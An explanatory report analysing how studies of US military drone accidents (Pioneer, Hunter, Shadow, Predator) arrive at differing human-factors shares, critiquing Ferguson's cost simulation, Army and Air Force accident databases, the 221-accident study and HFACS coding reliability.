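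The job was harder because left and right were reversed for the pilot when the drone flew towards him. If the drone drifts to his left on its final approach, he has to push the stick left to bring it back to his right. If he instinctively pushes right, the drone turns further to his left, and he may push harder in the same wrong direction as the error grows. Close to the ground, he may have only a few seconds to notice the mistake.

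The reversal is also more complicated than swapping left and right. When the drone flies across in front of the pilot, a turn moves it mostly towards or away from him, which is hard to judge by eye. Climb and descent work the same way throughout, so he has to reverse only the turn control in his head. A pilot on board never faces this because he turns with the aircraft. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, listed this inconsistent mapping between controls and movement as one of three main flight-control problems in drones.

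Nobody knows how many of the 46 landing errors were due to the reversal, because the summaries were too short to separate it from crosswinds, misjudged distance or a moving ship. Practice may also have helped less than it should have. External pilots trained on a small drone that flew differently from the Pioneer, and Ferguson worried that it taught them some wrong habits.

### Would a better engine have helped?

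Ferguson predicted that a better engine would make little difference to either readiness or the cost of accidents, even though engine failures figured in about a quarter of the later accidents in his data. He based this prediction on a computer simulation of a year's flying, which he set at 1,930 hours.

The program treats accidents as a Poisson process: they happen at random around a fixed average rate, and one accident does not change the chance of the next. It draws a random time until the next accident, then a severity class, then a cost. The average cost is $812,000 for Class A, $480,000 for Class B and $88,000 for Class C. At the end of the year it works out a score from the number of accidents in each class:

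readiness score = 3A + 2B + C

Ferguson simulated 1,000 years for each cause of accidents, then repeated the simulations with the accident rate cut by 10, 30 and 50 percent. If the score for a simulated year was above 21, the fleet was not ready for its missions that year.

| Accidents simulated | Yearly cost | Yearly cost at half the rate | Years ready | Years ready at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
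| All | $10.9 million | $5.6 million | 0% | 30% |
| Unsafe acts or supervision | $4.5 million | $2.5 million | 56% | 98% |
| Unsafe acts or conditions | $4.0 million | $2.2 million | 70% | 99% |
| Unsafe acts | $3.2 million | $1.7 million | 90% | 100% |
| Engine failure | $2.6 million | $1.5 million | 98% | 100% |
| Electrical failure | $2.2 million | $1.3 million | 99.8% | 100% |

Ferguson concluded that the Navy should spend its money on crew coordination training and on keeping experienced people in drone units, and that new engines or waterproofing would probably cost more than they saved.

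The readiness result follows largely from Ferguson's decision to simulate each cause as though the fleet had no other accidents. Engine failures alone add about 9 points a year to the readiness score, far below the limit of 21, so the simulated fleet is nearly always ready even without engine improvements. Unsafe acts and supervision, each simulated alone, add about 19 points, just under the limit, where a modest reduction has a large effect. The real fleet had all these accidents at once. At Ferguson's overall accident rate it would score about 45, and halving only the accidents from unsafe acts or only those from supervision would leave it well above 21.

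He also combined human causes in pairs but kept the mechanical ones separate. If few accidents involved both engine and electrical failures, the two together add about 17 points a year, the same as unsafe acts and conditions together. On this scale, an average engine accident is worse than an average human-factors one because it more often destroys the aircraft.

Ferguson's cost comparison depends on the assumption that every remedy would cut the accidents it targets by the same percentage, but he had no data on what any remedy would achieve. In his model, halving engine accidents saves about $1.1 million a year, while a 10 percent cut in accidents from unsafe acts or supervision saves about $0.3 million. A new engine that achieved the first would save more than three times as much as steadier postings that achieved only the second. He also left the price of the remedies out of the model,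 so it cannot support his view that engineering changes would cost more than they saved.

An automatic landing system did poorly in the simulation for the same reason as the engine. Ferguson modeled it as a reduction in unsafe acts, but unsafe acts alone left the fleet ready in 90 percent of years, so the system had little to improve. Yet it would have removed the external pilot from the task in which Williams found most of the Pioneer's human-factors accidents. Seagle had already proposed such a system for both runway and net landings. When Williams wrote in 2004, there were plans to automate the Pioneer's landings on ships, but the Navy had stopped flying the aircraft two years earlier and only the Marine Corps still used it.

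## The Army's Hunter and Shadow: low shares and thin reports

Like the Navy's Pioneer, the Army's Hunter needed an external pilot to land it by hand, while the newer Shadow had a launcher and an automatic landing system. The Army kept accidents of both aircraft in one database, so researchers can see roughly what changes when landing is automated. In most counts from that database, the human-factors share of accidents is low, between a fifth and a third.

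Manning, Rash and colleagues (2004) made the first of these counts in *The Role of Human Causal Factors in U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Accidents*. Williams searched the same database a little later and counted the Hunter and Shadow separately. *Review of U.S. Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accident Reports* (Feltman, Curry and Kelley, 2018) covered five later years, when the Army was flying many more drones.

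| Study | Period | Accidents | With human factors | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning and colleagues | January 1995 to February 2003 | 56 | 18 (32%) | Army investigators |
| Williams, Hunter | Up to April 2004 | 32 | 15 (47%) | Williams |
| Williams, Shadow | Up to April 2004 | 24 | 5 (21%) | Williams |
| Feltman and colleagues | Fiscal 2011–15 | 288 | 69 (24%) | Army investigators |

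Tvaryanas and colleagues, in their study of all the services, found human factors in 39 percent of Army accidents. All these researchers included less costly accidents, without which the Shadow would barely appear in the statistics. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) gives a total of 271 Shadow accidents. Only one was Class A, a collision with a C-130 transport over Afghanistan in 2011.

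### One list of accidents, sorted twice

Until October 2003 the Army investigated drone accidents as ground accidents, much as it would a truck crash. All 56 accidents in the first study fall under that rule. The report form had separate blocks for human error, the environment and "materiel", the Army's word for equipment. Investigators could fill in more than one block, but in 27 of the 39 accidents with a known cause they used only one. They recorded whether weather or equipment had contributed to the accident, but for people they recorded only whether "the individual" had made a mistake, yes or no. An investigator who thought that a poor display had misled a competent operator could reasonably have answered no.

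In the other 17 accidents, the cause was undetermined or the block was blank. Two of these accidents were recent, but some of the other reports had been incomplete for several years. The share is 32 percent only if none of the 17 involved human error. It would be 63 percent if all of them did, and it is 46 percent (18 of 39) if they are excluded.

Manning and colleagues coded the human-error accidents with both HFACS and the Army's own scheme, and found the same 18 accidents with each. This agreement means little, because they applied the schemes only to accidents that investigators had already attributed at least partly to human error, so neither scheme could have added any others.

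The schemes did sometimes assign blame differently. In one accident a student let a Hunter drift left and the instructor did not take over. The team classed the student's misjudgement as an unsafe act under HFACS, but under the Army's scheme they listed only the instructor's failure to act, a gap in training and a lack of formal procedures.

The team used HFACS and found unsafe acts in 11 of the 18 accidents, unsafe supervision in 9 and organisational influences in 8, but a precondition in only one. The Department of Defense's present rules would require at least one precondition for each of those unsafe acts. One external pilot steered the wrong way as his aircraft came towards him, and another cut the power because the aircraft seemed to be floating. The team coded both as errors of perception and recorded no precondition for either.

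Much of the information needed to identify preconditions was missing. Of the 56 reports, 21 did not give the operator's age. Eleven reports listed zero hours of sleep and zero hours on duty for the previous day, and the team discarded those answers.

### Individual failures and mountains

The Army's scheme has five types of failure, and one accident can involve several. Feltman and colleagues reported how sure the investigators had been of each.

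| Failure | Meaning | Manning and colleagues, 18 accidents | Feltman and colleagues, 69 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A trained person knew the standard and did not follow it | 61% | 93% (34 definite, 30 suspected) |
| Leader | A leader did not enforce the standard | 33% | 51% (7 definite, 28 suspected) |
| Training | Training was missing or insufficient | 22% | 41% (1 definite, 27 suspected) |
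| Support | People, equipment or services were lacking | 6% | 33% (12 definite, 11 suspected) |
| Standards | Procedures were unclear, impractical or missing | 44% | 23% (1 definite, 15 suspected) |

In almost half of the cases, investigators only suspected an individual failure, so the 93 percent does not mean that careless operators caused nearly all these accidents. At least 23 of the 69 accidents must carry both an individual and a training label, even though an individual failure means that the person had the training and a training failure means that somebody lacked it. The two labels may refer to different people in the same accident, or investigators may have used them loosely. Feltman's team thought that short staffing and heavy workloads in deployed units might explain many individual failures, but the accounts were too brief to confirm it.

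The team read the 69 accounts for common themes and found 13 accidents due to poor planning and a poor grasp of where the aircraft was. Many ended in controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft under control flies into the ground. Ten of the 13 happened in Afghanistan, and 11 involved Shadows. Planners had typically left too little height above the mountains, but in other cases they had chosen a position where the aircraft would lose its radio link. An automatic landing system does not help with such mistakes, because the aircraft flies the route it is given. The team suggested adding a terrain warning to the planning software, or simply studying the map more closely.

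Another seven accidents involved fuelling errors and ten involved maintenance errors. Williams kept maintenance separate from human factors, so his definition would probably exclude these 17, leaving 52 of 288, or 18 percent. Four times in the whole series, a drone took off with the cover still on its pitot probe, the tube that measures airspeed, a mistake that a checklist and a quick look would have prevented each time.

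The authors found no clear sign of fatigue. People involved in the human-error accidents had slept about eight hours on average in the previous day and had worked a normal shift or less. The one low average, 6.3 hours of sleep, came from three people in a single accident. These figures are weak evidence that fatigue played no part, because the authors did not compare these crews with crews whose aircraft broke down or landed safely, and the reports did not show who had just switched from day to night shifts.

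The journal version, *A Review of US Army Unmanned Aerial Systems Accidents* (Kelley, Curry and Feltman, 2020), covers the same 288 accidents and attributes about 76 percent to causes other than human error. But it concludes that the human contribution is unclear from the reports, and it calls for more rigorous investigations.

### Bad engines or thin reports

The simplest explanation for the low shares is frequent equipment failure. Feltman and colleagues found a very high level of technical failure in the Shadow, especially in its engine and flight-control electronics. They thought the Army's smaller, less mature aircraft "almost certainly" explained why its share was below the Air Force's 50 to 60 percent. This fits the earlier records, in which equipment played a part in 25 of the 39 accidents for which Manning's team had a cause.

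The old ground-accident rule probably explains little. It applied to the Hunter too, and Williams still found a human-factors share of 47 percent for that aircraft. The Army's share also didn't jump after the rule ended, though by then Shadows made up much more of the fleet.

Relying on the investigators' label is a bigger problem. Feltman's team examined only the 69 accounts of accidents marked as human error for human factors. If an engine failed and the crew wasted its chance to glide home, but the investigator recorded only the engine failure, the accident stayed among the other 219. For the true share to be one half, investigators would have to have missed a human cause in 75 of those 219, about a third. That is plausible. The Pioneer's share rose sharply once the Navy's reports became fuller, though that was probably only part of the reason.

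The evidence that engines and electronics were unreliable is good, but it doesn't show that crews contributed to only 24 percent of the accidents. That figure is better read as a minimum, because it counts only the accidents in which investigators noticed and recorded a crew's contribution.

### Landing by hand and landing by computer

Williams used the same database and method to sort the Hunter and Shadow accidents. The table leaves out maintenance, and some accidents appear under more than one heading.

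| Cause | Hunter, 32 accidents | Shadow, 24 accidents |
|---|---|---|
| External pilot's landing error | 7 | No external pilot |
| External pilot's take-off error | 3 | No external pilot |
| Other human factors | 5 | 5 |
| Automatic landing system | No such system | 6 |
| Aircraft failure | 16 | 10 |
| Unknown | 1 | 4 |

External pilots' errors account for 10 of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents, partly because of the reversed controls that also troubled Pioneer pilots. Without those ten accidents, the Hunter's human-factors share would be 5 of 22, or 23 percent, almost the same as the Shadow's 21 percent. The Shadow's launcher and landing system seem to have removed one large class of human error without affecting the rest.

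In one Hunter accident, someone on the ground had switched off the autopilot, and the pilot in the control station had no display showing that it was off. In another, the crew ignored the standard departure procedure and the aircraft hit a mountain. Two of the five Shadow accidents involved poor displays. In one of these, a command to stop one aircraft's engine reached a second aircraft.

Landing problems accounted for similar shares of the Shadow's and the Hunter's accidents. The Shadow's landing system failed in six of the listed accidents, or 25 percent, while external pilots made landing errors in 22 percent of the Hunter's. Williams classed the Shadow's six failures as mechanical but did not break them down further, so some may have happened because someone set up or maintained the system badly.

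None of this proves what effect automation had, because the two aircraft differed in other ways. The Hunter weighs about five times as much as the Shadow, has two engines and used a runway for take-off. The aircraft also had different crews and histories. The lists don't include the number of landings either. If the Shadow made several times as many landings per accident, its landing system was much safer than the Hunter's pilots, even though the shares are similar.

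Thin records may also understate the Shadow's human-factors share, because the mistakes its crew can still make, such as misreading a menu or missing an alarm, are the kind that tend to be missing from short reports. If crew error caused all four of the Shadow's unexplained accidents, that share would be 38 percent.

Rates from Feltman and colleagues help a little. In fiscal 2011–15, the Hunter and Shadow had nearly the same rate of human-error accidents, 12.8 and 11.9 per 100,000 flight hours. But the Hunter could stay up for 8 to 12 hours and the early Shadow for only 4 or 5. If every flight had lasted about that long, the Hunter would have had 1.3 human-error accidents per 1,000 flights and the Shadow 0.5. The Hunter's figure depends on only seven accidents, one of which resulted from a planning error, and half of the Shadow's 50 resulted from planning, fuelling or maintenance errors unrelated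 to landing. A proper test would compare one aircraft type's accidents per landing before and after the Army fitted an automatic landing system.

### More human error in fewer flight hours

Feltman's team expected the share of accidents caused by human error to grow as engineers fixed the Shadow's faults, and it did. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), an article from the Army's safety centre, attributes 40 percent of Shadow accidents in fiscal 2019–21 to human error, up from 17 percent in the previous three years. Equipment still caused most drone accidents.

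The human-error share seems to have risen because people made more mistakes per flight hour, not because better engines reduced other accidents. Between fiscal 2017 and 2021, the Shadow's rate of Class B and C accidents nearly doubled. Suppose human error caused 17 of 100 accidents at first, and later 80 of 200 in the same number of flight hours. Human-error accidents then rose almost fivefold, and accidents from other causes also rose, from 83 to 120. This is only a rough guide, because the periods behind the two sets of figures don't match exactly.

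Lack of practice is one possible explanation, because the Shadow fleet's yearly flying fell from 77,286 hours to about 30,700. That explanation fits the Army's Gray Eagle, a larger relative of the Predator, less well. Its flight hours fell 30 percent in fiscal 2021, but its human-error share, which averaged 41 percent over five years, did not change. Equipment had been the main problem in fiscal 2016, when the magazine Army Aviation reported a spike in Gray Eagle accidents.

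Koch blamed skipped checklists and weak supervision. Three of his four examples are errors in preparing an automated function. One crew did not load the terrain data into the control station, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Another did not correctly load the instructions for a lost radio link and left an antenna pointing the wrong way, so the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel. A third launched in the wrong control mode, and the aircraft nosed down straight after take-off.

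The latest yearly figures, in the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025), include no breakdown of causes for drone accidents. The centre did publish one for Apache helicopters, and blamed human error for eight of their nine Class A flight accidents that year. The Shadow flew only 10,541 hours in fiscal 2024 and had 13 Class B and C flight accidents, a rate of 123 per 100,000 hours. The Army's crewed aircraft had 8 per 100,000 hours, even with Class A accidents included. The Gray Eagle had one Class A accident in 64,516 hours, a rate of 1.55, lower than the crewed rate of 1.90 and far below its own five-year average of 6.03. A single accident early in fiscal 2025 put its rate for that year at 10.19.

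## The study of 221 accidents across the US services

The most quoted figure for the human-factors share of drone accidents, 60 percent, and the highest, 79 percent for the Air Force, come from the same study. Three Air Force researchers, Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable, published it as a technical report, *U.S. Military Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Mishaps* (2005), and then as a journal article, *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2006).

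The study started with safety-centre records of 271 Class A, B and C drone mishaps from fiscal years 1994 to 2003. Removing target drones, which the military flies for gunners and missile crews to shoot at, left 221 accidents: 127 from the Navy and Marine Corps, 51 from the Army and 43 from the Air Force.

Two coders read the records, assigned HFACS codes to the human causes, and discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus. One accident could have several human causes and a mechanical one as well. The coders translated the investigators' findings into a common vocabulary but did not reinvestigate any accident to test whether those findings were right.

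### Four shares from the same accidents

The coders found only human causes in 53 accidents, only mechanical causes in 70, and both in 80. The cause of the other 18 was unknown. The share of accidents attributed to human factors therefore depends on what an analyst counts.

| What counts as a human-factors accident | Accidents | Share of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human cause, including maintenance errors | 151 | 68.3% |
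| Any human cause in operating the aircraft, from the crew up to the organisation | 133 | 60.2% |
| An unsafe act | 84 | 38.0% |
| Human causes with no mechanical failure | 53 | 24.0% |

The 60.2 percent therefore includes many accidents in which nobody found a mistake by the crew. In 49 of the 133, the human causes lay entirely in preconditions, supervision or the organisation. The share of accidents with an unsafe act, 38 percent, is a better measure of how often operators made mistakes.

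Mechanical failure played a part in 150 accidents (67.9 percent), more than human factors did. It was the only known cause in 31.7 percent of accidents, compared with 24.0 percent for human factors. Another 80 accidents involved both, and choosing one main cause for each could put the human-factors share anywhere from 24 to 60 percent.

People who quote the study tend to leave out these overlaps. Adams reported the 60.2 percent just after the Pentagon's 17 percent, although the 17 percent mostly concerned aborted missions. More than twenty years after the technical report, DroneLife (2026), a trade publication, cited 60.2 percent of 221 accidents as proof that the aircraft was not the weakest link in uncrewed aviation, although the same data would support the opposite conclusion slightly better.

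### When an unreliable part counts as a human failure

Tvaryanas and colleagues used the organisational category for design and purchasing even when a part was simply unreliable. If an engine failed in flight, they could record both a mechanical failure and an organisational failure in procurement, because the service had chosen to buy that engine. Presumably, some of the 80 accidents with both kinds of cause were counted that way only for this reason.

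The researchers regarded poor reliability as a foreseeable result of how the services acquired drones. When an engine keeps failing in the same way, the cause lies in a decision about the reliability requirement, the acceptance of a cheaper part or the choice to put the aircraft into service before the faults were fixed. In Reason's terms, that decision is a latent failure. An analyst who writes only "engine failure" gives the people who run the next purchase no reason to change it. The Pentagon has admitted that it cut corners to make drones cheaper, which supports this account.

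*State of science: evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of the field, argues for shifting attention from individual error to the failure of whole systems. On that view, examining the pilot's last mistake is often the least useful way to find a remedy.

People design, buy and maintain every machine, so if buying an unreliable part counts as a human-factors cause, an analyst can find such a cause behind almost any mechanical failure. Counting all the mechanical accidents in this study that way would raise the human-factors share to 203 of 221, or 92 percent, and to 100 percent of the accidents with a known cause. Most readers expect a human-factors share to separate problems with people from problems with machines, and it would no longer do so.

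The procurement code also does little to help choose a remedy when a part is unreliable, since "engine failure" and "failure to buy a reliable engine" both call for a better engine. The code is more useful when a control station is confusing. Nothing in the station is broken, so a mechanical label doesn't fit, and "pilot error" would leave out the people who approved the display.

Tvaryanas and colleagues were right that purchasing decisions cause accidents, but counting those decisions together with the crews' mistakes makes the total hard to interpret. It would be clearer to report separately the accidents whose only human cause was the purchase of an unreliable part. Removing them would lower the total from 60.2 percent, but not below 38 percent, because all the accidents with an unsafe act would remain.

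Comparisons with crewed aircraft have the same problem. O'Connor reports that human error causes more than 80 percent of accidents in US naval aviation, citing an earlier figure. Unless the analysts behind that figure also counted unreliable engines as human failures, comparing it with the 60 percent for drones mixes two definitions and understates the gap.

### Why the services differ

The human-factors share was twice as high in the Air Force as in the Army. Counting only unsafe acts changes the picture.

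| Service | Accidents | Any human cause | Unsafe act | Human causes but no unsafe act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 43 | 34 (79.1%) | 24 (56%) | 10 (23%) |
| Navy and Marine Corps | 127 | 79 (62.2%) | 44 (35%) | 35 (28%) |
| Army | 51 | 20 (39.2%) | 16 (31%) | 4 (8%) |

The Navy's share of accidents involving any human cause is 23 percentage points higher than the Army's, but its share involving unsafe acts is only about 3 points higher. Most of the difference between these two services therefore comes from causes further up the organisation, including procurement, rather than operators' mistakes. The Air Force's share is well above both on either measure, but it had only 43 accidents, so each one changes its share by more than two points.

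The effects of service and aircraft type are also hard to separate. The Navy's accidents largely involved the Pioneer and the Army's mostly involved the Hunter and Shadow, while the Air Force flew the Predator. A difference between services may therefore reflect how their aircraft were landed, since crews landed the Pioneer by eye and the Predator by camera. Tvaryanas and Thompson later avoided this problem by studying only the Predator.

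Tvaryanas and colleagues also looked for conditions that predicted an unsafe act. They used logistic regression, a method for outcomes that either happen or don't:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that an accident includes an unsafe act. Each *x* stands for one HFACS category, such as crew coordination, and equals 1 if the coders found it in the accident and 0 if they did not. Each *b* measures how strongly that category is associated with unsafe acts, with the other categories held constant. If *b* is 0.7, the odds of an unsafe act are about twice as high when the coders found that category.

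The models picked out different categories in each service:

| Service | Categories that predicted unsafe acts |
|---|---|
| Air Force | Technological environment; cognitive factors |
| Army | Organisational processes; psycho-behavioural factors; crew coordination |
| Navy and Marine Corps | Organisational processes; inadequate supervision; planned inappropriate operations; physical environment; technological environment; cognitive factors; psycho-behavioural factors |

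The technological environment includes displays, controls and automation. Cognitive factors include distraction and channelized attention, which means focusing so hard on one thing that everything else goes unnoticed. Psycho-behavioural factors include overconfidence and complacency. Oncu and Yildiz (2014), in *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents*, give the more specific problems behind the Navy's list, including poor written procedures, gaps in training, weather that restricted vision, and controls and switches.

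The Air Force result is plausible for an aircraft whose pilot depends on screens for nearly everything. Skill-based errors, such as slips in technique or attention, were also more common in the Air Force, while violations were more common in the Army.

The models are still a weak basis for ranking causes. Tvaryanas and colleagues used a stepwise procedure, in which a computer adds or removes categories according to statistical tests. With few accidents and many candidate categories, this procedure can easily select some by chance and exaggerate their effects. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome for every predictor. The Army had 16 accidents with an unsafe act and three predictors, or about five cases for each. The Navy had 44 such accidents and seven predictors, or about six for each. Only the Air Force comes close, with 19 accidents without an unsafe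 act and two predictors. All three services fall further short if every category the computer tried is counted as a predictor.

The coders also did not measure the predictors independently of the errors. An investigator who decides that a pilot forgot to check the altitude will look for a reason, and may write that the pilot was concentrating on something else. A coder then records both an unsafe act and channelized attention. The two are associated in the model, but part of that association comes from the investigator's explanation of the error.

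### Thirteen cases of automation

The coders used the "automation" nanocode in only 13 of the 221 accidents (6 percent), although these aircraft rely heavily on automation. Ten of the 13 were in the Air Force, where they made up 23 percent of accidents, two were in the Navy and Marine Corps, and one was in the Army. Oncu and Yildiz found the code twice among 287 causal factors in Navy records from fiscal 2011 to August 2014.

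These low counts don't show that crews and automated functions worked well together. If an automatic landing system fails and the aircraft hits the runway before anyone can intervene, a coder may record only a mechanical failure. If the system works as designed but the crew enters the wrong command, the coder may choose "procedural error", which Oncu and Yildiz say includes errors in using automated systems.

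Other cases may be coded under displays or crew coordination. Suppose an autopilot disconnects, the control station gives no clear warning, and each of the two crew members assumes the other is watching the altitude. An analyst could reasonably code automation, instrumentation, cross-monitoring between crew members, or all three. Searching only for "automation" would miss the problems with instruments and feedback to the crew, which came up six times in Oncu and Yildiz's data, compared with twice for automation.

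The Army's single case is especially doubtful. Williams found six failures of the Shadow's automatic landing system in Army records from a period that overlaps heavily with this study's. Those failures were evidently either missing from the 221 accidents or coded differently.

### Causes that investigators left out

The coders could work only with the causes that investigators had recorded. As with the Army's reports, an investigator who found a broken engine may have looked no further. The crew's actions get more attention when nothing is broken. Hindsight can also lead investigators to overstate crew error, because a choice that seemed reasonable during the flight can look careless after a crash.

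The records cannot show whether investigators overlooked human contributions to some accidents. If they did so in a third of the 70 accidents attributed only to mechanical causes, the true share involving human factors would be about 71 percent instead of 60.

The services also collected different information. The Army's ground-accident form left little room to explain why an operator made a mistake, while the Navy's reports had become more detailed by then. Applying the same codes to both could not correct for that difference. Only 4 of the Army's 51 accidents were attributed to human causes without an unsafe act, a low count that such a form would tend to produce.

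### How well coders agree

Two coders working by consensus give each accident one set of codes, but another pair might have agreed on a different set. Researchers have tested how consistently different coders apply the military's version of HFACS, mostly using crewed aviation accidents.

O'Connor gave the task to 123 naval aviators who were training as safety officers. They had two hours of hands-on practice with the system. Each coded a written account of one of two real accidents, 58 of them an aeroplane accident and 65 a helicopter accident. He measured agreement on each nanocode with an index called *r*wg:

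*r*wg = 1 − (variance of the coders' answers ÷ variance expected from random answers)

For a yes-or-no choice, the agreement index is roughly 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion of coders who selected the nanocode. It is 0 if the coders split evenly and 1 if they all agree. O'Connor took 0.6 as substantial agreement, which requires about 89 percent of coders to give the same answer.

The aviators were better at rejecting causes than at selecting them. Of the nanocodes that most of them rejected, 72 percent reached 0.6 for the aeroplane accident and 88 percent did for the helicopter accident. No nanocode that at least half of them selected reached 0.6 in either accident. If the weather was fine and the pilot was healthy, coders can dismiss dozens of nanocodes without much thought. They have more trouble deciding whether a pilot was overconfident or complacent, partly because the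 official definition of complacency mentions overconfidence.

The aviators also often disagreed with two human-factors experts. The experts chose 21 nanocodes for the aeroplane accident, and the aviators agreed with them more often than chance on only six. The experts' choices included a misread instrument, which about 15 percent of the aviators selected.

Coders still disagreed after more training and discussion. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 trained officers code an interview with someone involved in a dangerous aviation incident. The average kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance where 1 is perfect, was a respectable 0.75. Yet at least half of the officers agreed on only 22.5 percent of the nanocodes that anyone selected. The average was high largely because the officers agreed on which nanocodes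 did not apply.

O'Connor and Walker (2011) came closer to a real investigation in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*. They divided 204 trainee safety officers into 30 simulated accident boards and gave each board evidence from one of two accidents. Members could discuss the evidence within their board, but at least half of the boards agreed on only 14.6 percent of the selected nanocodes. This matters for the 221 accidents because it shows that a group can reach a consensus and still differ from other groups.

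The developers of HFACS draw a more favourable conclusion. In *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham, of the Air Force Safety Center, objected that three of these papers had found poor agreement on the causes themselves, and that eight of the 14 were not designed to test reliability. Shappell replied that the military had added the nanocodes, and that their faults should not count against the original system of 19 categories. He thought the military should cut the number of nanocodes before abandoning HFACS.

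Both positions fit the evidence reasonably well. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) found HFACS reliable both between coders and when the same coder repeated the task. After attending two-day workshops, 125 safety professionals sorted 95 causes into the 19 categories. Ergai and colleagues supplied the causes, five for each category, so the coders didn't have to find them in accident reports. Coders seem able to sort a clearly stated cause into a broad category, but they have much more difficulty reading a whole account and picking the same detailed causes from it.

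The military tried to simplify its list of nanocodes. *A Comprehensive Effort to Arrive at an Optimally Reliable Human Factors Taxonomy* (King, 2015) describes how a team cut the number from 147 to 109 by merging or removing rarely used codes, and wrote a checklist to guide investigators. Kappa reached 0.847 at the broadest level of the system, but King concluded that the system still needed more work.

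These results cast more doubt on the detailed causes assigned to the 221 accidents than on the total attributed to human factors. Two coders can disagree about whether a pilot was complacent or overconfident and still both count the accident as human-factors. But the count of 13 automation cases depends on a single nanocode, and a different pair of coders might have found six or twenty. O'Connor chose accidents with a range of human causes, so his results don't show how often coders would disagree about whether an engine failure had a human cause at all.

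### Sixty-five percent of what?

Oncu and Yildiz, two Turkish officers studying at the US Naval Postgraduate School, found that 186 of the 287 causal factors in 68 Navy drone events, or 65 percent, were human. Because this is a share of factors, it does not show how many of the events involved human factors, so it is not the independent support for the 60 percent that it appears to be.

Counting by factors and counting by accidents can give very different results. In one event, a heating part meant to keep ice out of the carburettor failed in flight. Investigators listed that failure as the only material factor, along with eight human factors, including the design of the ice warning system and training that had not prepared the crew to recognise icing. The event is 89 percent human when counted by factors, but it counts once as human and once as mechanical when counted by accidents. A thorough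 investigation nearly always adds more human factors than mechanical ones because HFACS divides human causes so finely.

Only 22 of the 68 events were Class A, B or C mishaps. The other 46 were "hazards", which the Navy defines as real or potential conditions that could cause harm. Because most of the events were not accidents in the usual sense, the 65 percent can't confirm a figure for accidents.

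Oncu and Yildiz's second exercise is more informative. They took the human-related findings from three Air Force reports on Predator crashes, coded them without looking at the investigators' codes, and then compared the two sets. The investigators had coded 11 findings in the first two crashes. Oncu and Yildiz gave the same code alone in five cases, the same code plus another in four, and a different code in two. They worked from the exact wording of the findings, so the differences came from how they classified the findings rather than from different accounts of what had happened.

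In the first crash, a Predator hit the ground on a night approach to Djibouti in May 2011. The pilot had compared the aircraft's altitude readings and believed they matched to within 100 feet, but the main navigation system was reading 420 feet higher than a separate GPS receiver. The investigators gave this finding no human-factors code. Oncu and Yildiz thought it looked at first like a material fault and suggested the code for acquisition and design. They finally chose "expectancy", a perceptual factor, because they thought the pilot had seen the match he expected.

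## The Air Force's Predator and Reaper: crew error, control stations and engines

The Air Force's share of 79 percent, the highest in any of these studies, came from only 43 accidents, most of them involving Predators. The Air Force flew the Predator until 2018 and still flies the Reaper, its larger and faster successor. Other researchers have studied the same fleet using different records, some with many more accidents, and none found a share as high as 79 percent.

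### Shares from 42 to 67 percent

Williams used public summaries of 12 Class A Predator accidents from 1999 to 2003. He found human factors in eight of them (67 percent), aircraft failure in five and maintenance problems in two. Some later papers, including *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018), give the number of Predator accidents as 15. That is the total number of Air Force reports Williams collected, three of which concerned the Global Hawk.

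Tvaryanas and Thompson examined all 95 Predator accidents and safety incidents that units reported to the Air Force Safety Center in fiscal years 1997 to 2005, and found crew failures in 48 (50.5 percent). According to Jaussi and Hoffmann, only 54 of the 95 were accidents with at least $20,000 in damage, and the other 41 were near misses. The share for accidents alone could therefore be anywhere from 13 percent (7 of 54), if crew failures played a part in all 41 near misses, to 89 percent (48 of 54), if they played a part in none.

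Jaussi and Hoffmann also describe a 2013 study by Giese, Carr and Chahl, who examined 52 Class A accidents to Predators and Reapers from 2004 to 2012 and found human error in 42 percent of them. Operator error was the main cause in 59 percent of those, or about a quarter of all 52.

The largest set comes from *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (Taranto, 2013), a master's thesis by an Air Force major. Taranto started with 149 reports of Class A, B and C accidents from fiscal 2006 to 2011. Investigators had entered HFACS codes in 88 of them, or 59 percent. The Air Force had filed 48 of these under operations, 35 under logistics and maintenance, and 5 under miscellaneous.

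| Study | Accidents | Records | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 12, Class A, 1999–2003 | Public summaries | Any human factor, maintenance excluded | 67% |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 95, fiscal 1997–2005, including 41 near misses | Safety-centre files | Any crew failure | 50.5% |
| Giese and colleagues | 52, Class A, 2004–12 | Public legal reports | Any human error | 42% |
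| Giese and colleagues | The same 52 | Public legal reports | Operator error as main cause | 25% |
| Taranto | 149, Classes A to C, fiscal 2006–11 | Safety database | Any HFACS code | 59% |
| Taranto | The same 149 | Safety database | An HFACS code in an operations accident | 32% |

The gap between 42 and 59 percent partly reflects which reports the researchers could get. Taranto's 88 human-factors accidents happened over six years, and at least 50 were Class A under the cost thresholds of the time. Giese and colleagues had only 52 Class A accidents of all kinds over nine years, so their list cannot be complete. Bad landings often leave the aircraft damaged, and a legal investigation may be optional in such cases, so the public reports probably omit many crew errors.

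Writers often cite Taranto's thesis for its "88 human error-related mishaps". He had already removed the 61 accidents without a human-factors code, so the 88 alone cannot show what share of accidents involved human error. The 48 crew-related events that Tvaryanas and Thompson went on to analyse in more detail have the same limitation.

### Errors that keep recurring

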